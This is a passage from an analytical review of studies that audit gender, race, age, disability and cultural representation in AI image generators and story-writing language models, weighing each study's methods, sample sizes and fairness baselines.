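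This is a problem for Ferreira, who cites the paper as evidence that models amplify the bias in their data and attributes the amplification to the strong links that marked traits form inside the model. The results support the importance of marking, but through a simpler mechanism, since the training images with plain captions already show fewer women. The effect on users is the same either way, because they type short prompts, and a short prompt produces a more lopsided set of pictures than the data as a whole.

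Amplification also varies by occupation. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which also compared LAION pictures with Stable Diffusion's output, found about the same gender bias in both for coaches, but less in the output for designers.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) made a similar comparison for people in general. It analysed 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, and 10,000 pictures that a later model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), generated for the prompt "a photo of a person". The LAION faces were 63% White and evenly split between men and women. The generated people were 47% White, 33% Black and only 3% Asian, and 65% were male.

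AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the training data can't fully explain the model's biases. For gender, their comparison has the same weakness Seshadri and colleagues identified. AlDahoul's group chose LAION pictures whose captions contained "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man", so many of the female faces came from captions with "woman". The pictures captioned simply "person" may have shown more men.

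Marking can't explain the result for race so easily. If captions tend to mention race only for people who aren't White, the images whose captions don't mention race should have a larger share of White people than the data as a whole. A neutral prompt should then produce a larger share of White people than the LAION sample contains, but it produced a smaller one. The cause may be later tuning or a difference between the sample and the images SDXL was trained on. Whatever the cause, a dominant group's share can shrink as well as grow between the data and the output.

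### Tuning to users' preferences

After the main training, developers often adjust an image generator to produce pictures that people like. Asking people about every picture would take too long, so developers train a reward model on past human choices to predict how highly people would rate new pictures. They can then adjust the generator to raise the predicted ratings.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how raising an image's score from a reward model changes the person in the picture. They began with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and searched for random noise from which the generator would produce, for example, an Asian woman. Then they kept the prompt and the generator fixed and changed the noise step by step to raise the score. With the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the pictures of non-White people turned into pictures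 of White people, and with another, HPS, 89.2% did. White people almost always stayed White. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

The researchers found a likely reason by having the reward models score sets of similar pictures of people of different races. ImageReward and HPS generally ranked the White people highest, even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest".

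These effects are large, but the method optimises one picture at a time in small, fast generators. Developers who tune a whole model use a different procedure, which could produce a smaller or larger shift.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tuned whole models, and the generated faces became younger and more female. This is partly because of the people whose choices train reward models. In an experiment with 47 participants, people tended to rank pictures of faces they found attractive as better, even when the instructions asked about image quality and both pictures were real photographs. Several reward models also scored attractive faces higher, and their scores fell when the researchers edited a face to look chubbier.

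This kind of tuning can override even an explicit request. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator's pictures averaged 0.15 on a 0-to-1 attractiveness scale. After the researchers optimised the noise for a higher HPS score, they averaged 0.87. Older and heavier people may therefore go missing because of a preference for good looks, and an audit that counts only race and gender would not detect this.

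The two studies used different reward models and methods, and their results on gender point in different directions, so preference tuning doesn't have one fixed effect on women's share. Mannering and colleagues tested five preference models and found that attractiveness had the least effect on ImageReward, which turned many women into men in the other study. The choices people make when comparing pictures also matter. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in collections of human preferences, then tested for them in reward models trained on such data.

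### What outsiders cannot know about closed models

Developers have become less willing to say what data they trained their models on. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but Taylor and colleagues note that for version 3.5, in 2024, it said only that it used a wide variety of data, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". OpenAI describes the sources for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in similarly broad terms.

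Without the data, outsiders can't count how many of the pictures captioned "doctor" show women, or see which pictures the filters removed. They don't know whether the developer rewrote the captions to look more like real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. They usually can't see the sampling settings or the preference data either, and the product may rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. Ferreira's explanation for the twenty white male judges fits what researchers have found in open models, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the data used to train DALL-E 3.

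Outsiders can rule out one possible cause by changing the prompt. If "female doctor" reliably produces women and "doctor" produces only men, the model has learned to draw female doctors, so a complete lack of training pictures can't explain their absence from the "doctor" images. This test doesn't separate the effects of captions, sampling and tuning.

A fix that works for one cause may do nothing for another. In the invented example, a developer could add 500 photographs captioned "female doctor", and women would still be 5.9% of the pictures captioned "doctor". Deleting the word "female" from the existing 150 captions instead would raise women's share to 20%, but the model would then have no examples labelled "female doctor".

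## Who appears when the prompt does not say

Outsiders can audit a commercial image generator by counting the people in its pictures, even though they usually can't see how it acquired its defaults. The simplest audits run a neutral prompt hundreds of times.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood on 28 January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestrio ran every prompt 400 times on each generator, producing 3,200 pictures, and used face-analysis software to estimate each person's gender, race and age.

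In pictures from Google's and OpenAI's image generators, software labelled 96.4% of the people White. It labelled nobody Black or Asian in Google's 1,600 pictures. In OpenAI's 1,600, it labelled 38 people Black, six Asian and nobody Middle Eastern. Children and old people hardly appeared in either set.

The two generators had opposite gender defaults. Google's drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. Women make up 61.5% of the combined set, a milder imbalance than either generator produced on its own.

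### Small changes of wording, large changes of gender

The prompt mattered as much as the product, at least for OpenAI's generator.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Most English speakers would treat these prompts as interchangeable. But an auditor who tried only "someone" would conclude that OpenAI's generator shows too few men, and one who tried only "a human being" would find almost no women. Running a prompt 400 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but the estimate may not hold for a synonym.

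Adjectives can have an even larger effect. In March and April 2025, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a competent person or a warm person (*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of the 1,344 pictures they generated, 768 came from prompts that specified a man or a woman, so only the other 576 show who appears by default. The researchers judged gender by eye.

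Women appeared in 141 of the 192 pictures of "a person" (73%), although the researchers had predicted more men than women. For "a competent person", women appeared in only 45 of 192 (23%). SDXL showed women in 56 of its 64 pictures of "a person" but in none of its pictures of "a competent person".

Adding "warm" changed almost nothing. Of those 192 pictures, 137 showed women, and the generators drew about as many women without any adjective. Only "competent" changed the share of women noticeably. This is easy to miss in *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, a blog post from the German research institute bidt, which compares only the two adjectives and correctly describes their results as almost the reverse of each other.

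SDXL's results also conflict with an earlier audit of the same model. AlDahoul and colleagues got 65% men from "a photo of a person", while Weinmann and colleagues got 87.5% women from "color portrait photograph of a person". The teams may have used different settings, but the word "portrait" may also be enough to shift the model toward other kinds of pictures, such as fashion and studio photographs.

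The language of the prompt can also affect who appears. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight models whose weights anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Kolors, one of the Chinese models, drew women 46.2% of the time when asked in English for a portrait of a person, but only 0.3% of the time when asked in Chinese with no word that indicated gender. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop.

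In many European languages, the usual word for an occupation is also its masculine form. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* reports that these forms gave the most skewed pictures in a comparison across several languages. Gender-neutral wording reduced the skew only slightly, and the pictures then matched the prompts less well.

Several image generators show mostly women for "a person", so women are not always left out when the prompt is neutral. The evidence of omission is much stronger for prompts that suggest competence or authority, and a fair result on one kind of prompt does not predict a fair result on the other. DALL-E 3 drew women in 31 of 64 portraits of "a person" in the audit by Weinmann and colleagues, but all twenty judges it drew for Ferreira were men.

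### Ordinary tasks and older people

People are more likely to want a picture of someone waiting for a bus or paying a bill than a picture of "a human being", and these scenes are also closer to what Ferreira means by normal life.

For the June 2025 workshop paper *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti asked ChatGPT-4o to draw 36 everyday activities, including kneading dough with a mixer, withdrawing cash, booking a doctor's appointment by phone and video calling relatives. The prompts were in Italian and didn't indicate gender or age. The researchers made each request three times, once in a chat where they also questioned ChatGPT about its pictures, once in a chat that covered several similar activities, and once in a separate new chat.

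Of the 108 pictures, 73 showed a man alone, six showed a woman alone, and three showed a figure that looked like a mannequin. No picture had an older woman as its main character. Older people made up 16 of the 156 characters, and only two of them were women, both in groups. Even this count is too high, because the researchers describe most of the older main characters as men in their forties or fifties. The clearest exception was a man of sixty or seventy with a newspaper and a voice assistant.

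The study is small, and the researchers included a piece of technology in every activity, partly because they expected it to bring out stereotypes of young men. The study therefore doesn't cover activities such as visiting a friend or gardening without a tablet. But the technology was often something ordinary that older women use, such as a washing machine, a telephone or a radio.

De Ninno and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's attempts to reduce gender bias put men into pictures of activities associated with women, but not women into pictures of activities associated with men. They also asked ChatGPT to explain its choices, but its answers are weak evidence because it described a man doing yoga in one picture as a woman.

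Much larger audits also show this shortage of older people. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" with each of the eight models they tested. In six of the models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39, and all eight showed far too few people over 60.

The models can draw older faces when given certain prompts. When Wei and colleagues asked for "an angry person", the average share of faces aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%, and the faces also became more male. In Study 1 of *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026), portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed almost exclusively men, who were white and usually older, though all the portraits came from one generator, Midjourney, in 2023. An older man may well appear if the prompt calls for a scientist or an angry person,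 but the studies identify no similar prompts for older women.

### White by default, with exceptions

The eight downloadable models defaulted to White people less consistently than Balestrio's figure of 96% would suggest. On average, 49% of their faces looked White, though the share was above 80% for three models (Proteus, SANA and Kolors). Another, the Chinese model Hunyuan, drew Asian people about 90% of the time.

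Where a model was developed explains little of this. Most of the Chinese models showed White people more often than their share of the world's population would predict, and three of the four showed more of them when prompted in Chinese than in English. Wei and colleagues found far larger differences among models from the same region than between the average Western model and the average Chinese one.

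The average is even more misleading for Black people. Qwen and Wan2.1 drew Black people about 20% of the time, above the 16.9% share of the world's population that Wei and colleagues estimate. Four other models drew them less than 1% of the time. The mean across all eight models is about 8%, and only FLUX comes close to it.

An audit that counts one trait at a time can also miss people who belong to more than one group. Wei and colleagues found that Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the generated faces. If age, gender and race were independent, these women would make up about 5.3% of the world's population (0.627 × 0.497 × 0.169). The real gap is probably larger, because Africa's population is younger than the world's, which makes 5.3% an underestimate.

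Most of the models that lack young Black women, though, lack them because they rarely draw Black people of either sex. A separate effect would show up as fewer young Black women than expected from the model's own totals for young people, women and Black people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew six per 1,000 faces when about 23 were expected, a gap too large to be chance. FLUX drew 19 when 25 were expected, and Qwen drew 17 when 21 were expected, but these differences could easily be chance. Wan2.1 drew 64, which is above the world share but well below the 93 expected.

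### How many pictures an audit needs

Many claims of omission rest on a count of zero, and the calculation for the forty conference pictures applies to any of them. If a group's long-run share is p and the pictures are independent, the chance that the group appears in none of n pictures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group appears in 5% of a model's pictures, it will be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and from a set of a hundred only about 0.6% of the time. Someone who generates ten pictures of a street and sees nobody in a wheelchair has therefore learned very little about how often the model shows wheelchair users.

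The formula also gives the number of pictures an audit needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a group at least once, an auditor needs about 3/p pictures, where p is the group's share. That is 59 pictures for a group with a 5% share and 299 for one with a 1% share. An auditor who wants to compare twenty occupations needs that many pictures of each.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the likely upper limit on a group's share when a sample includes none of its members. If 20 generated judges include no women, the generator's long-run share of women is unlikely to be above 14%. That is enough to show a problem if half of judges ought to be women, but not if the right figure is 10%. For SDXL, which produced no women among 64 competent people, the limit is about 4.6%. If older women were the main characters in 10% of ChatGPT-4o's everyday scenes, there would be only about a 2% chance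 of finding none in the 36 pictures that De Ninno and colleagues made in separate chats.

These limits assume that the pictures are independent of each other, so they are less reliable for the pictures of judges, which Ferreira requested in batches. Starting a new chat for each picture reduces this problem, but the results still depend on the choice of prompt. Even a hundred thousand portraits of "a human being" would not show who appears in pictures of a bus stop.

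A count also describes the generator's defaults only under test conditions. People who type three words and take the first result will see those defaults constantly, while those who add details such as "a woman in her seventies" may never see them.

### Three standards for a fair share

Auditors disagree about what to compare their counts with. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, identify three standards in the research. In ten pictures of chief executives, a generator could match current statistics by showing one woman, since about 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives are women. It could show five for equal numbers, or over-represent women to make up for past exclusion and show as many as ten.

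Whether an auditor finds an omission can depend on the benchmark. If women make up 10% of a group, a generator that matches that share on average will still show no women in about 35% of batches of ten images (0.9¹⁰). An auditor who wanted equal numbers of women and men would call the same generator badly biased.

Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States what gender mix they thought appropriate in AI-generated pictures. Each participant estimated the real share of men or women in six categories, including nurses, firefighters and thieves, and then considered eleven pictures of one category. Each picture showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten. Participants' choices were close to their own estimates and differed clearly from an even split in all six categories.

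This is a point against auditors who treat an even split as the obvious standard for occupations. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle the matter, because what users prefer may not be fair. Users can also be wrong about the facts. Someone who thinks 2% of firefighters are women will be content with a generator that shows hardly any. And the experiment covered only gender, so it doesn't show how often people expect to see a wheelchair or a headscarf.

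For the prompt "a person", population statistics and an even split give almost the same target for gender, because about half of all people are women. The target for race depends on which population is used. Hunyuan draws Asian people 90% of the time, which is too often compared with the world population but almost exactly right for China, where about 91% of people are Han Chinese. By that Chinese standard, the other three Chinese models show too few Asian people. Similarly, some Western models seem to draw far too many White people by world standards but are much closer to the populations of Europe and the United States.

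As with the US census, the right comparison depends on who uses the generator.

Wei and colleagues found too few older people in the models' images whether they compared the images with the population of the world, of the United States and Europe, or of China. Among the groups in these audits, the evidence of being missing on every reasonable baseline is strongest for older people.

### Judging people by how they look

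A generated person has no gender or ethnicity beyond what the picture shows, so auditors can't check their labels against how that person identifies. They can only estimate what gender and ethnicity a viewer would perceive, and most of them do this with software that makes mistakes.

Balestrio's tables show how serious the software's mistakes can be. The study also measured skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The software labelled 38 people from OpenAI's generator Black, yet only about four pictures in that set had skin of type IV or darker. For the prompt "an individual", about 25 of Google's pictures had skin of type V or VI, yet the software labelled nobody in Google's set Black. People of any race vary in skin colour, and Balestrio notes that lighting and make-up affect the measurements, but it is hard to see how both sets of figures could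 be right. Both methods found that light-skinned people dominate, so that broad finding still holds, but the exact counts for small groups, including the zeros, are much less reliable.

Wei and colleagues tested their software more thoroughly. On photographs of real people, it identified gender correctly 97% of the time and race 90% of the time, but it often confused Latino and Indian people with other groups. Nineteen human volunteers also mixed up Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so the researchers combined all three groups into one category, "Others". This makes the remaining figures more reliable, but if a model drew enough Latino people, it could leave out Indian people entirely and the audit would not detect it.

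Software of this kind also recognises only two genders, so it can't show whether non-binary people are missing. Many other traits have no reliable visible sign, so even a human auditor couldn't tell whether a picture of an office includes someone who is deaf, gay or Jewish.

An early audit of religion had this problem. In August 2022 Ferreira and colleagues used DALL-E mini, a small free generator, to make 600 pictures from 60 prompts such as "religious person", "pious child" and "holy women". They predicted that recognisable Christians would appear more often than members of other religions. Three of the researchers separately judged each picture.

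The results only partly supported the prediction. Christians were the most common recognisable group for three of the five adjectives. Muslims were the least recognisable group on average, although Islam is the world's second-largest religion. Buddhists and Hindus appeared more often than their numbers would suggest. Many figures had no clear religion. The "devout" men and women often looked like pop groups or people dressed for a night out, perhaps because the training data contained few pictures captioned with that word.

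The judges relied on clothes, symbols and buildings. They might count a man in a robe as Muslim if he stood in front of a mosque, but not if the background was blank. This was sensible, but it meant they could recognise believers only when something marked their religion. They would have labelled a Muslim or a Christian in jeans "indistinct". If Christianity is treated as the norm (the exnomination that the study set out to find), Christians might be the ones who appear without symbols. The count of visible Christians could then be low because Christianity is the default, and the study could not distinguish this from a generator that ignored religion.

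### Characters in generated stories

A language model has an option that an image generator usually lacks: it can decline to give a character a gender at all.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied how often models take that option. They gave six language models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a river, farm, kitchen or store. They collected 23,800 stories and classified the animal's gender from the pronouns.

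In 57.2% of the stories, the animal was called "it" or had no pronoun. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. Mistral Medium produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats.

People also favour male animals, but less strongly than the models do. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* completed nearly the same story, and 13.4% of them made the animal female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to do so, but they compare the models' stories from all four settings with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so people were about five times as likely as the models to make the animal female.

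The researchers suspect that developers train models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and that female characters disappear as a side effect. Tarleton Gillespie, whose 2024 work they cite, also noticed that models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving the subject of an ambiguous story a gender, and attributed this to deliberate intervention. The river stories partly fit this explanation. Compared with the human ones, the share of neutral animals was 19 percentage points higher, the share of males was about a fifth lower, and the share of females was about four fifths lower.

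The neutrality explanation fits the differences between the models less well. If neutrality reduced the number of female characters, the most neutral models should have the fewest. OLMo3 left gender unspecified in 85.3% of its stories, more than any other model, yet it had the second-highest share of female animals. When it did specify a gender, it used female about 22% of the time, close to the 25% in the human survey. GPT-5.1 left gender unspecified least often and used female less than 3% of the time. A strong bias toward males seems to cause most of the shortage of female characters, and neutrality mainly makes that bias harder to see. Walsh herself calls the neutrality explanation a hypothesis in the University of Washington Information School's *AI nearly erases female animal characters in kids' stories* (2026).

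A neutral story about people also loses its neutrality once someone illustrates it, as Ferreira's judges showed, although an illustrated bear can stay ambiguous.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

The older audits are partly out of date on gender. According to Balestrio's summary, Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. By 2025 and 2026, several generators produced mostly images of women for similar prompts. Weinmann and colleagues and Balestrio suggest that developers' corrections may have caused the change.

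A generator that draws women 99% of the time for "a person" has replaced one default with another. The correction towards women seems not to apply to every prompt, since the generators that favoured women for "a person" drew far fewer of them for "a competent person". It has also had no visible effect on age. Google's generator, which had the strongest lean towards women, drew people who looked 26 on average.

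Newer products aren't reliably better on race either. In the audit by AlDahoul and colleagues, SDXL, from 2023, drew White people 47% of the time for "a photo of a person". The two commercial generators that Balestrio tested in 2026 drew White people about 96% of the time. The studies used different software and slightly different prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The same is true of stories. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male and 1.8% female, compared with 40.2% and 2.8% for the older GPT-4o.

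OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, and Balestrio's figures may not hold for them. In the past, a new version has sometimes made the missing group appear much more often by default and sometimes much less often, so a new count is needed to show whether a current product has fixed the problem.

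## Where groups do appear: background roles and special settings

A group that seldom gets the main role in generated pictures may still appear in the background or in a few particular settings. The twenty white male judges come from a set of 80 pictures, and for each picture Ferreira recorded both the main figure and who stood in the background.

### Eighty illustrated episodes

The pictures show judges, poets, pastors and rappers, four occupations for which images from an older generator, DALL-E mini, had not matched US labour statistics. Its judges and poets were mostly men, and about half of its pastors and rappers were non-White.

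For each occupation, Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write ten short episodes with a neutral tone and ten with a slightly negative one, all without names or demographic details. In one, a poet lectures at a university and a professor challenges the poet's interpretations. The session ends in applause, but the poet is still bothered by the criticism. Ferreira then gave ChatGPT ten episodes at a time to illustrate with DALL-E 3.

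Most audits use prompts of a few words. Ferreira hoped that longer prompts would mention places, moods and actions that lead the model to show different groups, revealing which details matter. Instead, the resulting pictures were even more uniform than DALL-E mini's.

| Occupation (20 pictures each) | Main figure a woman | Main figure non-White | At least one woman in the background | At least one non-White person in the background |
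|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Pastor | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Poet | 4 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Rapper | 0 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| All 80 pictures | 4 | 8 | 60 | 25 |

The tone of the episodes made little difference. Five of the ten rappers in negative episodes were non-White, compared with two of the ten in neutral ones, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Ferreira concludes that women and non-White people appeared much more often as onlookers than as main figures. The counts don't quite establish this, because each picture has one main figure but may have dozens of people in the background. Women were 5% of the main figures. If they were also 5% of the background figures, a picture with 27 background figures would include at least one woman about 75% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁷), which is the rate Ferreira found. Many of the pictures probably had smaller crowds, in which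 case women were more common in the background than among the main figures.

The evidence is weaker for non-White people. They were 10% of the main figures, and if they made up the same share of people in the background, four background people would be enough to explain how often they appeared there. If the rappers are left out, it would take about 16. Ferreira didn't count everyone in the pictures, and only that count could settle the question.

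Ferreira reports that the courthouse scenes had almost no non-White people, even in crowds of dozens. The people on trial were White too, so the pictures avoided the stereotype of White judges sentencing non-White criminals, but only by leaving non-White people out of the justice system. Ferreira calls this "swapping one problem for another".

### How far the counts can be trusted

Ferreira treats women as the majority of American judges and poets, but official figures don't clearly confirm this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* reports that women made up 52.5% of "judges, magistrates, and other judicial workers" in 2019, so their share of judges alone could be below half. It doesn't list poets separately, though women were 63.5% of writers and authors. Among clergy, 20.7% were women and 79.1% were White.

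The judges are the most surprising result by these figures. If each picture were an independent draw from Americans in that job, all twenty judges would be men about once in three million tries. All twenty pastors would be men about 1% of the time, and all twenty would be White about as often.

But Ferreira requested the pictures in batches of ten. If the first picture in each batch completely determined the gender of the other nine, the twenty judges would amount to only two draws, and both would be men 23% of the time. The dependence was probably weaker than that, since each batch of poets had two women and eight men. Ferreira also coded all the pictures alone, so nobody checked the labels, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

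The cause of the uniformity is also uncertain. Ferreira suggests that long episodes bypass the measures OpenAI uses to vary the people in its pictures. ChatGPT-4o did vary the pastors when the task drew attention to demographics. In written episodes that had to state the pastor's race and gender, 15 of 20 pastors were non-White and ten were women. But Ferreira didn't ask DALL-E 3 for the same occupations with short prompts, so the study can't show that length caused the uniformity.

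Results from other audits conflict. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), DALL-E 3 showed women in 3.2% of its pictures of occupations that employ similar numbers of women and men in Finland, while another generator, Ideogram, showed them in 48.4%. That suggests DALL-E 3 could leave women out even without a long episode. Yet *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women as chief executives, pilots and scientists. *GLEaN* (2026), which used more than 1,000 pictures for each short prompt, found that 96% of pastors and 74% of judges were men. Compared with those figures, the share of men in Ferreira's results looks typical for pastors but unusually high for judges.

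### The poet at the festival

Of the 20 poets, the only one who wasn't White appeared in an episode about a "cultural festival", where a poet performs alongside musicians and dancers. The episode doesn't mention a country, but DALL-E 3 drew what looks like a group from the Indian subcontinent. The other 19 poets appeared in cafés, radio studios and similar places.

This is consistent with non-dominant groups appearing mainly in marked contexts, but it is a single picture. The episode also differed from the others in its music, dancers and crowd, any of which might have influenced the result.

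Ferreira explains the white pastors in a similar way. The episodes placed pastors in radio broadcasts, a community garden and church council meetings. None involved a mostly Black congregation or the civil rights movement, where Ferreira thinks Americans more readily expect a Black pastor. This may well be right, but with no such episode in the set, the pictures can't show whether one would have produced a Black pastor.

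The rappers fit the theory badly. Hip-hop began among Black and Latino New Yorkers, and for many people the word "rapper" suggests a Black performer. The occupation should therefore have acted as a marked context, but 13 of the 20 rappers were White, and some of the non-White ones had overwhelmingly White audiences. Ferreira takes most real rappers to be White, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count rappers separately, and its figure of 78.9% White covers all musicians and singers. OpenAI's efforts to avoid racial stereotypes may have produced the White rappers by cancelling the association where it was strongest.

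### Wheelchairs as the sign of disability

Audits of disability usually name it in the prompt, so they mostly show how models depict disabled people on request. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) presents the largest, INCLUDE-BENCH, which has 352 prompts. A typical one is "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". Other versions replace "disabled" with "impaired", "mobility impaired", "blind", "deaf", "deafblind" or "mute", or name no impairment. Some prompts add a place, such as a museum, and others an activity from the ICF's areas of participation. Seventeen models each generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

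The researchers cropped each picture to its largest person and used software to sort the crops into ten clusters of similar images. In two clusters, which held about 22% of the pictures, the typical person used a wheelchair. Prompts with "disabled" or "mobility impaired" produced 90% of the images in one of these clusters and 81% in the other, although they made up a quarter of all the prompts.

In the same data, one prompt in eight named no impairment, but these prompts produced at most 2% of the images in the first wheelchair cluster and at most 10% in the second. Their scenes included parks, museums and public transport, where wheelchair users could be expected. This suggests that wheelchair users seldom appear unless someone asks for a disabled person. The clusters sort images only roughly by appearance, however, so they can't be used to calculate the share of wheelchair users in ordinary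 scenes. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* after closely studying 180 pictures from SDXL, in which the default person was white, able-bodied and masculine-looking. They chose prompts to bring out privilege and disadvantage, so their pictures can't be used to calculate a rate either.

Naming a disability also changes the age of the people pictured. Older white women were nearly 20 times as common in pictures of "mobility impaired" people as in pictures that named no impairment, while young Asian men were a tenth as common. Older women are among the people most often missing from generated scenes of daily life, so impairment may be one of the few special contexts in which they appear. Even then, they don't appear in every setting. In the wheelchair clusters, women were mostly at home, in cafés or cleaning,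 while men were more often commuting, doing sport or visiting museums.

Generated images of disability can also show wheelchair users so often that other disabled people are left out. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used SDXL and DALL-E 3 to generate 100 pictures each of "a person with a disability", a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. It then used the caption-matching model CLIP to score how similar the sets were, with identical images scoring 1.

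| Compared with "a person with a disability" | SDXL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For both models, the general request came closest to mobility impairment. The differences are modest, especially for DALL-E 3, and lighting and backgrounds also affect the scores. But the scores are consistent with INCLUDE-BENCH's finding that models have a default way of depicting disability. Someone whose disability doesn't involve a wheelchair, such as the former Paralympic swimmer Jess Smith, who was born without part of one arm, may be missing even from pictures of disabled people.

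Lichtenberg and colleagues attribute the default to how stereotypes generally work, since people remember a group by whatever most sets it apart. A wheelchair identifies a disabled person at a glance, while a deaf person reading in a park may look like anyone else. Wheelchair pictures also got the highest CLIP scores for matching their prompts, so developers who use such scores to filter or tune their models could unintentionally strengthen the default.

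Auditors also have trouble with less visible disabilities. Several clusters mixed pictures of deaf people with those of people with no stated impairment. INCLUDE-BENCH leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see. It also relies on software throughout and has no disabled people among its judges.

### Who gets the leading role

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's DALL-E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting". The visibly disabled people in the pictures seemed to be listening to someone else lead the meeting. The problem disappeared when the researchers changed "disabled" to "blonde". They chose this as a striking example from the first page of results and didn't measure how often it happened.

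In *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, Ertman (2025) used DALL-E 3 to generate 50 images for each of four prompts. The model always showed a disability when asked for a "person with a disability" or a "patient with a disability", and did so 92% of the time when asked for a doctor with one. The images of a person showed a wide range of disabilities, but 94% of the disabled doctors had a physical disability and the rest had a sensory one.

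The fourth prompt asked for a disabled doctor with a patient who wasn't disabled. But 64% of the pictures showed a doctor without a disability, and 70% showed a disabled patient. DALL-E 3 could draw disabled doctors, but when the picture included a patient, it often produced the usual arrangement of a disabled patient with a doctor who wasn't disabled.

Another possible explanation is that image generators often attach a description to the wrong person or object, so that a request for a red cup and a blue plate produces a blue cup. If DALL-E 3 had given the disability to one of the two people at random, about half of the doctors would have lacked one, and the actual figure was only a little higher, at 64% of 50 pictures. The figure for patients is harder to explain by chance. A comparison with the reverse prompt, a doctor without a disability and a patient with one, is missing. If DALL-E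 3 rarely made a mistake on that prompt, the likely cause would be its association between patients and disability, but if it made just as many, the cause would be a general tendency to misplace descriptions.

*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) compared DALL-E 3 pictures of two people with pictures of one. Gender bias in the two-person pictures was much higher for occupations associated with men and somewhat lower for those associated with women. This suggests that a group's share of single portraits is a poor guide to the roles its members get when other people are in the picture, and most scenes of work and public life contain more than one person.

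### When the prompt names a culture and the picture loses it

*Going PLACES* shows that naming a culture is often not enough to make it appear, so marked features don't reliably bring out the groups they refer to. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states wrote their own prompts, saw up to 12 pictures per prompt from several models, and submitted those they considered harmful.

A request for "vada pav", a potato fritter in a bun, produced burgers and French fries. An image of the Hindu goddess Saraswati showed her holding a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument that identifies her. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery produced a White man operating on a sheep, presumably because "Ewe", the name of a people of Ghana and neighbouring countries, is also the English word for a female sheep.

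The surgeon example counts as erasure by any standard, because the prompt specified who should appear. It also shows a limit of Ferreira's account, since a marked word can make a group appear only if the model has learned to connect the two. Here the model seems to have used the word's more common English meaning. The substitute is not always Western. Participants in Punjab who asked for the festival of Diwali got pictures of Holi, and a prompt for the boar-headed god Varaha produced the better-known, elephant-headed Ganesh.

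When images did show people from participants' own regions, they sometimes placed them in a stereotyped version of daily life. Requests for ordinary streets, homes and workplaces produced poor and dirty ones, occasionally even when the prompt included signs of wealth.

These findings don't show how often failures occur, because the participants were looking for failures and submitted only those. The examples of replaced culture come from comments attached to about 15% of the submissions, and the analysis left out Nigeria because it had too few comments. The students were also younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than most people around them.

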